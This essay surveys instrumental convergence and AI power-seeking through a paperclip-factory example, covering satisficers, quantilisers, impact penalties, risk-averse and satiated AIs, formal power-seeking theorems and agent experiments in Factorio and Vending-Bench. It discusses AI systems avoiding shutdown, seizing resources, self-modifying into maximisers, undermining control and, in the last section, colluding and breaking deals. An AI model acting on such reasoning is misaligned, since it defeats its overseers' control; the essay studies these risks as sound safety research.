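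The size of the charge therefore matters little compared with what it covers. If it applies only to electricity on the factory's own meter, the controller can use a contractor's data centre without being charged. If the charge has a maximum, further use adds no charge once the maximum is reached. An ordinary company account covers a good deal if the controller has to buy its land, power and machinery. But it leaves out anything the controller can use without paying, and any harm to other people that the company isn't billed for.

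One reader of *Superintelligence 12* proposed a budget of this kind that would limit the energy an AI could expend or the matter it could move, counting all activity under its control, but had no method for doing the counting. Another proposed limiting computing cycles and the area the AI could touch. A third argued that the problem was no harder than the original task, because anyone who can specify "make 10 paperclips" can also specify leaving the rest of the world as it was. That may be true of a system that understands instructions in English, but if a controller maximises a number, its designers have to turn "the rest of the world" into terms in the score.

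A deadline can limit expansion in some of the ways a penalty would. If the order has to be complete by Friday, nothing the controller does on Saturday can change whether it was, so the controller gains nothing by checking then. Before Friday it still has a reason to install spare machines, but only those it can get running in time.

### Accepting a plan that is good enough

The controller could also stop searching once it finds a plan with, say, a 95 per cent chance of success. Accepting any option above a threshold is called *satisficing*, a word the economist Herbert Simon used for how people actually make decisions.

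The 95 per cent threshold allows the modest plan of running the single machine, but it also allows building a thousand machines, and it doesn't favour either plan. Bostrom's reply to the proposal, as Danaher reports it, is that nothing guarantees the AI would reach 95 per cent in a way that a human would find natural. Danaher was unsure what to make of so many remote possibilities, and most plans a program would find first are indeed ordinary. A planner that starts from the current schedule and changes one thing at a time will probably stop close to the current factory. But this protection comes from the order of the search, so a planner that searches more widely could lose it even if the threshold stays the same.

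Arbital adds that if a satisficer can modify itself, replacing itself with a maximiser is probably an acceptable plan. Its rule allows it to build another satisficer but doesn't forbid it from building something else. Similarly, in a much simpler factory, a controller allowed to buy scheduling software could meet its threshold by buying software that maximises output, which would bring back the original objective.

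*Aspiration-based* agents narrow the choice further. In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024), the agent aims for an expected total inside a target set, then uses separate performance and safety criteria to choose among the actions that achieve it. The target can cover several quantities, and the agent never adds them up into one score. The paperclip workshop might aim for 1,000 to 1,050 clips and 40 to 50 kilowatt-hours of electricity. A plan that ran a thousand machines at full speed would miss both ranges, but the agent might still choose a plan that included a thousand idle machines, unless the designers had included machinery among the quantities or the safety criteria.

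### Sampling from ordinary plans

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the *quantiliser*, a rule for choosing actions with a mathematical guarantee. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes, it starts from a base distribution of actions, such as the actions a human might take, weighted by how likely a human is to take them. It ranks these by the objective and picks at random from the best fraction, q. With q = 0.1, it picks from the top tenth.

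Picking from the top tenth makes any particular plan at most ten times as likely as it was in the base distribution. The expected harm, however harm is defined, is therefore at most 1/q times that of picking an ordinary plan. Suppose one in every 100,000 plans that plant managers propose would poison the local river. A 0.1-quantiliser has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of picking such a plan, and a 0.01-quantiliser at most a 1 in 1,000 chance. These limits hold even if nobody knows in advance which plans are dangerous. Taylor also showed that no other rule with the same limit on harm achieves a higher expected score.

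The drawback for a factory is that plant managers often propose expansion. If a fifth of their proposals involve new machines, and those are expected to produce the most clips, then the top tenth consists entirely of expansion plans and the quantiliser will always choose one. It will almost never choose to turn the county into a wire mill, because managers almost never suggest it. Quantilising therefore doesn't prevent expansion, but it does usefully limit it to roughly the scale that people already consider.

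The guarantee also weakens over repeated decisions. A controller that quantilises afresh every day can make each day's choice ten times as likely as it would be without quantilising, so a particular sequence of ten choices can be up to ten billion times as likely. If the harm comes from the combination, as with a long series of unremarkable purchase orders, limiting each choice separately gives little protection. MIRI acknowledged that quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games and where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

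*Embedded Agency* (2019) asks where a trustworthy base distribution would come from and how to choose an acceptable level of risk. Lowering q appears to improve performance, perhaps until a sudden failure, while raising the risk. An owner who watches only output will therefore be tempted to keep lowering it.

The sources disagree about whether a quantiliser would remain a quantiliser. MIRI expected it to avoid handing its decisions to a maximiser if the base distribution treats that as bizarre. According to *Embedded Agency*, it has no special reason to preserve its own method in the systems it builds. Both can be right, depending on the base distribution. If the distribution is based on managers who routinely buy optimisation software, delegation is ordinary. If it treats every possible option as equally ordinary, the argument from human habits no longer applies, and *Parametrically Retargetable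 Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) includes such quantilisers among the decision-makers that tend to seek power.

### Charging for side effects

An *impact penalty* targets premise 6 by lowering the system's score for each change it makes to the world beyond its task. It is difficult to measure change without listing everything that matters. Alexander Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), sets out one measure, *attainable utility preservation*. It penalises the difference between how well the system could pursue a range of other goals after an action and how well it could have pursued them after doing nothing.

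This penalty suits the factory well because a second wire-bending machine would also make the controller better at producing hooks or springs, so the penalty rises even if nobody listed machinery as something to penalise. If the machine would add 500 clips and raise the measure by ten units, any weight above 50 clips per unit stops the purchase. But the designers have to choose that weight. Expansion goes ahead if the weight is too low, while a very high weight may stop the controller from replacing a worn-out machine, because a replacement improves its abilities too.

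Another weakness, according to Arbital, is that a system that minimises its impact is still optimising as hard as it can, only on a different quantity. It has a reason to search through strange plans for one that pushes the measure slightly closer to zero, so any flaw in the measure will matter. In a factory, it might even install equipment just to cancel out traces of the clip-making. Arbital therefore recommends combining a penalty with a small, clearly achievable goal and a method that stops the system from optimising either too hard.

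*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) describes an agent that ranks low impact strictly above its task. The agent first satisfies requirements such as telling the truth, then minimises its impact penalty, and only then pursues its assigned goal among the options that remain. It therefore won't cause an avoidable side effect, however many more paperclips that would produce. The proof needs the task score to stay within a fixed bound, since with an unlimited score enough paperclips would outweigh the higher priorities. The strict ranking also makes the agent give up expansion its owners would have welcomed, if a plan with less impact is available.

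### Short horizons and narrow goals

Designers can leave the score unchanged and shorten the horizon until kT, the horizon measured in payback times, is below 1. No new machine can then make back what it took to build before the horizon ends. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019) applies the idea to a much more capable system. Its agent works with a human operator in a sealed room and counts only the reward from the current episode. Opening the door ends the episode, so a factory outside could never increase that reward.

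Without the sealed room, how short the horizon must be to prevent expansion depends on technology. In the ten-machine paperclip factory, a new machine makes up for its own construction in fifty hours, so even a controller with a one-week horizon would benefit from building more. If robot factories ever double in days, as Forethought thinks possible, a horizon short enough to prevent expansion would also be too short for the controller to benefit from servicing its machines.

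Whether a goal's scope is *broad* or *narrow* depends on its limits on quantity, time and place. A narrow goal counts only a limited set of results, such as filling one order from this stock of wire by Friday. A broad goal, such as "as many paperclips as possible", counts results anywhere and at any time. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes tools as systems with local scope, and counts most existing AI systems as tools, including self-driving cars and robot vacuums that reason over fairly long horizons. A robot vacuum plans a route through the whole flat but has no use for a second vacuum. On this view, developers could very plausibly build even economically transformative AI by combining bounded tools.

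Combining tools with narrow goals takes some care. One tool might forecast demand, another schedule production, and a third order equipment whenever the schedule is full. If the factory cuts its prices to clear its stock, so that the forecast rises with every increase in output, the three tools will keep enlarging the plant even though none of their goals rewards expansion on its own. Some owners will still want a system with broader goals, since it can find opportunities that nobody thought to assign to a tool.

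### Bounded and satiable objectives in recent work

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies objectives that score only outcomes. Other objectives score actions directly, for example by how well they imitate a human's. The designer's true preferences are too complex to write down, so the agent maximises an approximation. Under the paper's conditions, a sufficiently capable agent will do worse than one that acts at random, unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what they want.

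The paper's example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. An agent acting at random would struggle to get a single change accepted, so causing serious harm would take competence. The proof assumes that the approximate objective has a highest-ranked outcome. This includes objectives with a ceiling, such as "exactly one million paperclips", whose score doesn't depend on anything the objective leaves out. However, a small factory with few possible outcomes may not meet the proof's conditions, and the result is about catastrophe in general rather than expansion.

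Marklund and colleagues also prove that limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and gives valuable results, but the right amount is hard to find. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), named after the rule that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target, argues for a limit on optimisation in principle because nobody can locate the breaking point in advance.

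Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes a bounded score for resources. An AI with wealth of w dollars would have the utility

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

which rises quickly at first and then levels off just below 1. Such an AI would take a 51 per cent chance of about $394 over a 50 per cent chance of controlling the universe. The purpose is to make bargains possible: an AI with unintended goals would accept a modest, fairly reliable payment in preference to an uncertain rebellion. Spread over time at a 10 per cent discount rate, $394 comes to about ten cents a day.

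The score never quite reaches its maximum, so expansion that is safe and free still raises it. Once the AI has $1,000, all the wealth in the world could add only 0.000045 to its score. It would turn down unlimited wealth if the attempt carried a 1 in 20,000 risk of losing what it had, but would accept if success were certain. Forethought concedes that extremely powerful AIs would still make the attempt if they were confident of winning. It also warns against making an AI too risk-averse, since such an AI would prefer stealing $10 with near certainty to a 51 per cent chance of earning $394.

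Developers may be able to train models to be risk-averse. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) found that, in models of 9 to 31 billion parameters, training general character was a viable way to instil risk aversion that carried over to unfamiliar situations. The amount of training text mattered far more than any other factor tested. It is still unclear whether the resulting preferences are consistent enough to make bargaining with the models feasible.

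Existing models are much less risk-averse than an AI that followed Forethought's curve would be. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) measured the risk premium, the share of a gamble's average value that a model would give up for certainty. Between the lowest stakes and $10 million, the premium rose from about 5 to 15 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5, and from 10 to 24 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5. Two smaller models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed close to risk-neutral at every scale. Even on a much flatter curve that Forethought also considers, with 0.000001 in place of 0.01, an AI would give up about 86 per cent of the average value of a coin toss for $10 million. Because the premium can rise with the stakes, a test with small sums can misjudge how a model will act when it controls a large budget.

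Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* proposes satisfying an AI's easily satisfied preferences rather than changing them. Developers could give a system that wants high marks from its grader nearly the highest mark on every task unless they catch it undermining their control, and add a small bonus for good work. A system that already receives 99 per cent of what it could ever get has little to gain from seizing the means to get the rest.

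Developers would first have to find out what the system's preferences are. When the proposal's author tried the procedure on Claude Opus 4.6, the model generally denied having any, though in one of two trials it reluctantly chose a donation to charity. Redwood Research also expects satiation to fail if the AI is very confident of taking control, or doubts that the developers will keep satisfying its preferences. Some preferences would also take a lot of resources to satisfy. If nine-tenths of a system's motivation is to get high marks and one-tenth is to make unlimited paperclips, guaranteeing the marks leaves the paperclip motivation to determine most of what it does next, although it could still lose its marks if anyone caught it misbehaving.

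## What the theorems about resources and power prove

The controllers discussed so far all had an objective that somebody wrote down. Instrumental convergence is a broader thesis that covers optimisers with almost any final goal. For years it was supported only by informal argument, but since 2016 several researchers have tried to prove versions of it. Most of their theorems concern options or "power" in a technical sense, though the earliest is directly about gathering materials and tools.

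### Resources that make actions possible

The model in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) is the closest to a factory, because the actions available to its agent depend on the resources it holds. The model divides the world into regions. At each step the agent splits its resources among the regions and chooses an action in each one. Some actions use up resources and others produce new ones. Machines and techniques also count as resources, so the agent can turn steel into parts only if it has a lathe. The agent carries out the plan with the highest total score across the regions. Each region is scored only on its final state, so delay doesn't lower the score.

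The central idea is a *cheap lunch*, a series of actions in one region that gives back everything it uses and also yields something extra. Suppose the paperclip factory has a yard full of scrap, and its lathe stands idle at night. If the controller uses the lathe to turn scrap into machine parts, in the morning it has both the lathe and the parts. A *free lunch* is a cheap lunch that needs no starting resources.

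Benson-Tilsen and Soares give solar panels as their example, since panels take energy to make and later return it. Their formal definition is narrower, because it requires every step to return the resources it used. A panel that needs a year to generate the energy used to make it qualifies only if one step of the model lasts at least a year. Similarly, stopping ten machines for five hours to build an eleventh qualifies only if one step is long enough for the eleventh to make up the lost work.

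They prove three theorems. The first two are about a region whose state makes no difference to the agent's score.

1. If the region offers a cheap lunch that needs only resources the agent's best plan leaves idle, then at least one equally good plan takes the lunch.
2. If the resources gained this way allow a higher score elsewhere than the agent could reach without them, then every best plan takes resources from the region.
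3. The second result still holds when the agent does care about the region, as long as the gain elsewhere is larger than the most that the region's state could add to or subtract from the score.

The proofs are short. Adding the lunch to a plan leaves the region's score unchanged and raises the score elsewhere, so a plan without it cannot be the best. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say the theorems will seem trivial to anyone who already finds Omohundro's argument obvious.

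The Bit Universe is a toy world that illustrates these results. Each of its regions is a row of bits. The agent can burn a bit, which permanently destroys it and yields one unit of energy. It can also use a unit of energy to flip a 0 to a 1, or the reverse. Its score is the number of 1s, weighted by region.

In one example, a yard has two bits, both 1, and a shop floor has two bits, both 0. Each 1 on the shop floor is worth one point, and each 1 in the yard is worth w points.

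| Plan | Score if w = 0 | Score if w = 0.4 | Score if w = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Burn one shop-floor bit to set the other to 1 | 1 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| Burn one yard bit to set one shop-floor bit to 1 | 1 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Burn both yard bits to set both shop-floor bits to 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The agent strips the yard whenever w is below 0.5, even though it values the yard somewhat. Above 0.5, it leaves the yard intact and gets only one point from the shop floor.

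A high weight doesn't mean that the agent leaves a region alone, though. If one of the yard's bits were 0 and w were 3, the agent would burn a shop-floor bit to turn that 0 into a 1, even if people preferred the yard as it was. Benson-Tilsen and Soares draw a similar lesson about the region where people live. An agent uses that region for materials if the region doesn't affect its score, and rearranges it to raise the score if it does.

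The model also implies that a maximiser able to mine asteroids would still gain from using the Earth, unless taking the Earth's resources used up more than it yielded. Sunlight alone delivers around ten million joules (about 3 kilowatt-hours) a day to each square metre of land. Two common reasons for optimism, that resources are plentiful elsewhere and that trade is useful for most goals, are therefore weaker than they seem. The agent in the model does trade, but only while trading gets it more than taking would.

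Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge the limits of their model. Their agent finds the exact best plan, which they compare to being more or less omniscient, so the theorems cannot be used to predict when a real program would discover such a plan. The regions in the model affect each other only through the shared pool of resources, whereas smoke from a real factory can drift into neighbouring regions. The agent is also separate from the world it acts on, so its actions cannot damage or improve the computer it runs on unless the modeller adds a special rule.

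The philosopher Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objects that the designers set the weights. They could give the region where humans live a large weight, and the same theorems would then predict that the agent moves resources into it. Thorstad adds that moving resources from one place to another is ordinary and often right, and that the theorems don't show that such transfers would grow until they ruin anyone.

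Both points are fair. In the example, a weight of 0.6 is enough to save the yard, but only if the score includes it. Owners who tell a controller only to count paperclips have given every yard, road and river a weight of zero. Thorstad's remedy is to change the objective, while the theorems cover the case where nobody changes it.

### Keeping options open

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) asked whether optimisers with different objectives tend to keep their options open. They did not model resources. They used Markov decision processes, the standard setting for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. The world is in one of a finite number of states, and each state has a reward. The agent's action, possibly together with chance, determines the next state. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later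 rewards.

They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. To measure it, they imagine many possible reward functions and average how well the agent could do under each of them from a given state s:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V* is the highest discounted total reward the agent could collect from s onwards. R(s) is the reward for already being in s, which the agent can no longer influence. The fraction in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

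Suppose each state's reward is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, independently of the others. A controller that has shut down for good stays in one state, so its POWER is the average reward, 1/2. A controller that can settle permanently into making either clips or hooks chooses whichever has the higher reward, so its POWER is 2/3, the average of the larger of two random rewards. If it could also choose springs, its POWER would be 3/4.

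These numbers depend on how one draws the rewards. Turner and colleagues therefore take any reward function and consider every way of assigning the same rewards to different states. "Most" then means most of these assignments. If a controller can shut down, make clips or make hooks, and the rewards are 3, 2 and 1, there are six possible assignments. Shutting down gets the 3 in two of them, so staying on is best in the other four.

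The general proof pairs each assignment of rewards that favours the smaller set of options with one that favours the larger set, made by swapping rewards between the smaller set and a matching part of the larger one. At least as many assignments therefore favour the larger set as favour the smaller.

This argument works for any γ, but it requires the larger set of futures to contain an exact copy of the smaller one, which is rare outside toy examples. Another theorem covers more environments and applies to agents that maximise their average reward over unlimited time. Only the states where these agents end up affect that average, and they tend to end up in the larger collection of lasting states. Shutdown is usually a single state with no way out, so most reward functions favour avoiding it.

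*Optimal Policies* guaranteed only that avoiding shutdown is best for at least half of the reshuffles in its small example. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* raised the guaranteed share to three-quarters and confirmed that more such symmetries mean a stronger tendency. For Pac-Man, it suggested that dying at once is best for the player under perhaps only one reward function in a million.

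Optimisers do not always head for the state with the most POWER, as a counterexample from Turner and colleagues shows. One route leaves three final states open, and another leads straight to just two of them. The first has more POWER, 3/4 against 2/3. But in two cases out of three, the best final state is one of those two, and the more powerful route only delays reaching it. Similarly, an optimiser running a factory that will make only clips or hooks has no reason to acquire the ability to make springs first.

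Turner and colleagues only conjecture that, when γ is close to 1, optimal policies would tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense. Their theorems don't settle the matter for a factory, because buying machines closes some options as it opens others. A controller with twenty machines can do everything that one with ten can, since it can leave ten idle, but buying the extra ten uses up money and steel that could have gone elsewhere. Turner and colleagues also caution that their results cover perfectly optimal agents in environments the agent can fully observe, and don't prove that superintelligent systems will seek power.

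### Four ways to have more power

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, looks for a result that depends less on how the agent's goals and surroundings are set up. In the paper's model, an agent moves through a decision tree, where some branches depend on its choices and others on chance, and reaches one of a finite number of outcomes. Each strategy gives a lottery, meaning a probability for every outcome. An agent has more power when it can choose from a wider range of lotteries.

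Tarsney assumes that the agent's goals are random in a weak sense: the draw favours no outcome over another, every range of preferences has some chance of being drawn, and the agent isn't indifferent between all outcomes. Power can then be a convergent goal to three degrees. Convergence is weak if a random agent is at least as likely to choose the more powerful position as the less powerful one, strict if the agent is more likely to choose the more powerful one, and absolute if the agent chooses it with probability 1. Which of these holds depends on what "a wider range" means.

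| The stronger position offers | Convergence that Tarsney proves |
|---|---|
| Every lottery the weaker one offers, and more | Strict |
| Room to shift every lottery the weaker one offers in any direction | Absolute |
| Every lottery the weaker one offers and more, after relabelling the outcomes | Weak |
| Room to shift every such lottery in any direction, after relabelling the outcomes | Strict |

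A purchasing account that costs nothing to hold fits the first row. The controller can ignore it, so having it never hurts and sometimes helps. All-purpose resources such as money and energy come closest to fitting the second row, because they can raise the chance of success at almost any goal. Tarsney admits, however, that this takes quite a bit of idealisation.

Relabelling lets us compare positions that lead to different outcomes. A controller that can make clips, hooks or springs has more power in this sense than one that can make only nails or screws, even though the first cannot make nails or screws. The results are weaker here because some agents most want nails and would prefer the second position.

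Even with relabelling, many positions cannot be ranked against each other. Suppose four outcomes are possible. One position lets the agent veto one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. Another lets it raise one outcome's chance to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others. An agent that is happy with anything except one disaster prefers the veto, because it is then certain to avoid the disaster, whereas the boost gives it only a 5/6 chance. An agent that cares about only one outcome prefers the boost, which gives it a 1/2 chance instead of 1/3. Without knowing which kind of agent is more common, nobody can say which position a random agent would choose. Tarsney uses this example to prove that no complete ranking of positions by power could predict random agents' choices.

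The difficulty largely disappears near *absolute power*, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No agent can do better than that, whatever it wants. In the example, the agent that cares about one outcome and holds the boost would accept up to a 50 per cent risk of failing completely in exchange for absolute power, but the agent that fears one disaster and holds the veto would accept no risk, because it already has everything it wants. Nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive, so the prediction is clearest for a system with a good chance of getting it. In a world with many strong competitors, where seeking power is risky and requires an agent to give up other things it values, Tarsney expects convergence to predict little.

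An agent can also have power in this sense without taking any from others. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, each of whom would go along with any suggestion. Each of them therefore has absolute power over the toppings. Conflict begins when agents want different things and won't give way, or when two factories need the same steel.

### Weaker biases

Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* starts by distinguishing between what is useful to have and what is worth trying to get, which informal arguments tend to blur. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve many goals, but Gallow isn't likely to try to become one, because the attempt would take a lot of time and have a high chance of failure.

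To see what an agent would pursue, Gallow imagines a superintelligence called Sia with random desires. The value she gives each complete way the world could turn out is independent of the others and has the same average. Her desires are then equally likely to favour either of any two acts open to her in a single decision. Some biases appear when she has three or more acts to choose from, or makes a series of decisions.

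Sia is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. The expected value of an act with uncertain results is an average over many possible worlds, so it tends to be middling, while an act with a certain result is more often either the best or the worst. Suppose she can choose one act with a certain result or either of two acts that are each a coin toss between different worlds. If the values of the worlds follow a normal distribution, she picks the act with the certain result about 37 per cent of the time and each coin toss about 32 per cent. In many decisions she is also more likely to keep her current desires than to change them.

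The remaining bias is towards choices that leave more options later. Suppose Sia can either take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait and choose one of nine later prizes. Today's prize is the best of the ten only one time in ten, so she waits in the other nine cases.

Gallow doubts that these biases amount to a tendency to gather resources or even to survive. New technology may leave more to chance, because its results are unpredictable. The bias towards having more choices later can also favour recklessness. In one example, Sia can take a safe option that ends the game or play a round of Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. Sia tends to pull the trigger. A bias also doesn't by itself make any particular act likely, since an act can be more likely than each of its alternatives and still be very unlikely.

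A good reply to part of this is that the even odds apply to any two complete plans, while instrumental convergence is mainly about first steps. Suppose a controller can reach two factory layouts with its present machines, and eight others if it first builds a new machine tool. Any one layout is as likely to be better than any other as worse. But the best of the ten is among the eight in four cases out of five, so the controller will usually build the tool. The bias Gallow finds towards actions that leave more choices for later also favours building it. Gallow adds that the answer depends on the particular decision, since a tool whose results are hard to predict would lose some of this advantage.

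The assumption that every world's value is independent is also strange. Under it, we could know how much Sia likes a world with a million paperclips and still know nothing about how much she likes a world with a million and one. Real objectives usually give similar scores to similar worlds. A system that wants more of something, whatever it is, has more reason to build than Sia does.

Gallow and Tarsney disagree about how informative a simple theorem about power can be. Gallow argues that if "power" just means being able to pursue one's ends without giving anything up, then power is obviously useful, but so are birthday candles that one can have without giving anything up. Tarsney replies that elementary results can still be informative. Tarsney's results imply that an agent may take risks to gain power, and they apply to survival, information and resources alike. Both accept that useful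 powers usually require giving something up, but neither has a general theory of what an agent will have to give up.

### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that are easy to run together:

- Some things would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of agents would probably pursue those things.
- They would probably pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

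Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he were certain of getting away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people's welfare. Many people want some money, few would rob a bank for it, and hardly anyone wants to rule the world. An argument that power is useful can't show that an agent who wants some power would try to take over the world. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly argue that a state can seek power without wiping out its competitors, since it may place at least a modest value on the people who live there.

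One of Thorstad's objections to Turner and colleagues is a thought experiment called Dreamland. It replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of states in which the agent only counts sheep. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave. If there are 97 states in Dreamland and three outside, and the agent can reach and stay in any of them, assigning rewards at random puts the best state inside Dreamland 97 per cent of the time. The reasoning which implied that most agents avoid shutdown would now imply that most agents choose to count sheep for ever.

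A defender of the theorems can accept this, but then designers have an easy way to make agents harmless. Or the defender can say that a sensible agent would treat all the sheep-counting states as much the same. In that case, the number of states never mattered, and the original argument for avoiding shutdown also loses its support.

A related objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, whatever agents with reshuffled values would do. Suppose someone values helping an old lady across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers produces a robber, but that doesn't mean this person came close to being one. Training and upbringing make some values far more likely than others.

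Turner and colleagues anticipated part of this. They note that counting every reshuffle equally is a choice, that some reshuffles are more likely than others in practice, and that designers try to specify good rewards. They reply that it may still be hard to find a reward that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. Tarsney likewise doesn't claim that real systems will have random goals, but points out that even a 50 per cent chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about.

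Thorstad is right that the theorems don't establish the catastrophic claim. Dreamland shows the problem with counting states especially clearly, because the result changes with how finely the modeller divides up the same activity. It is much less convincing as a safety measure, because an agent that wants something found only outside Dreamland will stay outside, however many states Dreamland contains.

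### When the objective is known

The owners of the paperclip factory wrote their controller's goal themselves, so they don't need to know what most goals would favour. The goal is to maximise the number of new clips. Dreamland contains no new clips in any of its states, so the controller never enters it. Its plans don't depend on whether a reshuffled objective would lead to hooks or to sheep.

The owners can still make the comparison behind the theorems of Benson-Tilsen and Soares with actual numbers, and they don't need a probability distribution over goals to do it. Suppose the only space for an eleventh machine is the staff car park. Over a 30-day month, the machine would add 665,000 clips, after making up for those lost while the workshop builds it. The controller builds there if its objective gives the car park no value, but keeps the car park if the objective gives it a value equivalent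 to 700,000 clips.

Gallow's question, whether extra capacity is worth what it uses up, also has a definite answer here. It depends on the payback time and the horizon, both of which the owners can estimate. Thorstad's bank example has little force against this controller, because a person who declines to rob a bank has other values that outweigh the money, while the controller values only its clip count. Anything that yields more clips than it uses up is worth pursuing for such a controller, so it takes little further argument to get from "useful" to "pursued", though it is no easier to show that the result would be catastrophic. How far the controller expands depends on how quickly returns diminish and which commands it has. For example, a controller that has ten machines and can add only one would stop at eleven.

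Knowing the objective also lets us see that a controller can expand its machinery while losing power. Suppose it can exchange a general-purpose lathe for three presses that make only clips. It may well lose power by the measure of Turner and colleagues, since the lathe would have served many other goals. It still makes the exchange if the presses produce more clips before the horizon ends. Owners who watched only for signs that their controller was keeping its options open would miss this kind of growth.

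The general theorems matter more when nobody is sure what the system's objective is. Training a system on a reward doesn't guarantee that it will adopt that reward as its goal, so its owners would have to reason about a range of possible goals. Thorstad and Gallow both insist that the relevant range is the one training actually produces.

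## What trained systems do when they can expand

A trained system's goals are hard to read from its internal workings, but researchers can put it in a situation where it could expand and watch what it does. Most recent experiments of this kind use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, with tools that let them act. If researchers ask a model to build a big factory, they learn whether it is competent. To learn about its inclinations as well, they can ask only for a profit or a finished job and see whether it seeks extra machinery, money or computing power.

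### Building the largest possible factory

*Factorio* is a video game about industrial growth. Players start with raw materials and open land, and build mines, furnaces and assembly machines that can eventually produce a rocket. *Factorio Learning Environment* (Hopkins, Bakler and Khan, 2025) uses the game to test how well language models can plan and run a growing factory.

At each step, the model plays by writing a short Python program, which the game runs. The model then reads the output, including any error messages, before writing the next program. The programs can use ten commands that look up information, such as the position of the nearest iron ore, and thirteen that change the game, for example by placing a drill or crafting a part. A program for a simple mine finds the ore, puts a drill on it, places a chest where the ore drops out and checks that the drill is running. The model's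 memory holds the last 32 steps in full and a summary of everything earlier.

In one set of experiments, each of 24 tasks asked a model to build an automatic production line for a single item, such as 16 electronic circuits a minute. The model started with all the machines it needed and every technology unlocked, and had 128 turns to get the line running. The easiest line took one or two machines and the hardest close to a hundred. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, succeeding in 21.9 per cent of its attempts, compared with 16.6 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 5.2 per cent for the smaller GPT-4o-Mini. Models often placed machines too close together to connect them, and broke working sections while trying to repair others. Hopkins and colleagues used 33 such tasks in the version they published at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, and again found that the models were weak at spatial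 reasoning.

The other experiment had no fixed target. Hopkins and colleagues put each model on a huge map, told it to "build the largest factory possible" and let it play for 5,000 steps in each of eight runs. The score was the total value of everything the model produced. The game assigns higher values to items that take more stages to make. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a median score of 293,206, compared with 54,998 for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, although Llama reached nearly as many of the game's milestones (26, compared with Claude's 28). Llama could make most of the same things, but it couldn't scale up their production.

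The game rewards something like the reinvest-then-produce plan, because players can use part of a factory's output for research that unlocks better machines. Only Claude consistently invested in research. It built and powered a laboratory, supplied it with the items that research uses up and, about 3,000 steps in, unlocked electric mining drills, after which it made iron plates faster. Most other models didn't plan nearly that far ahead. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash made more than 300 wooden chests by hand over 100 steps, and GPT-4o once repeated the same faulty command for 78 steps in a row. Hopkins and colleagues also credit GPT-4o with investing heavily in research in their introduction, but in their detailed results they credit only Claude.

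Hopkins and colleagues conclude that agents which invest in technology get much higher scores. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. Only one model invested consistently, and it was also the best at the 24 tasks, which involved no research. Its score rose from about 200,000 to 300,000 in the last 2,000 steps, after the drills arrived. That is a slower average pace than in the first 3,000 steps, when it gained 200,000, though perhaps growth would have slowed even more without the drills.

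The experiment can't show whether models are inclined to expand, because they were assigned to expand. The machines a model built counted towards its score, along with everything else it made. To test the paperclip argument, researchers would give a model a working factory, ask only for its product and let the model decide whether to enlarge it. Hopkins and colleagues suggest using their environment to study instrumental convergence, but their own experiments measure skill. All six models come from around 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to what the models of late 2026 could build.

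### Running a shop for profit

A model instructed to make money has to decide for itself whether growth is worth the cost. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tests this sort of judgement by having a model run a simulated vending machine. The model has only one machine, so stock is the main thing it can invest in.

In its best run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet handled the ordering well. In its shortest run, it couldn't get products into the machine, searched the web for a support team that didn't exist, and sent a notice that the business was closing. It later sent an email headed "EMERGENCY: Unauthorized Fees After Business Termination". The same model had invested in research in *Factorio*, but here it stopped trading because of a restocking problem.

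Andon Labs, an AI safety company, later made the test harder. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a version in which the agent runs the business for a simulated year and faces dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers demanding refunds. The score is the agent's money balance at the end. Unsold stock adds nothing to it, so a good strategy builds up stock while there is time to sell it and runs it down before the year ends. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000. According to Epoch AI, even the top models earn a small fraction of that.

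Andon Labs has also made models compete. According to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran rival machines on a busy San Francisco street for a simulated year and could email one another under pseudonyms. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. That isn't directly comparable with the $63,000, because rivals took some of the sales and pushed prices down.

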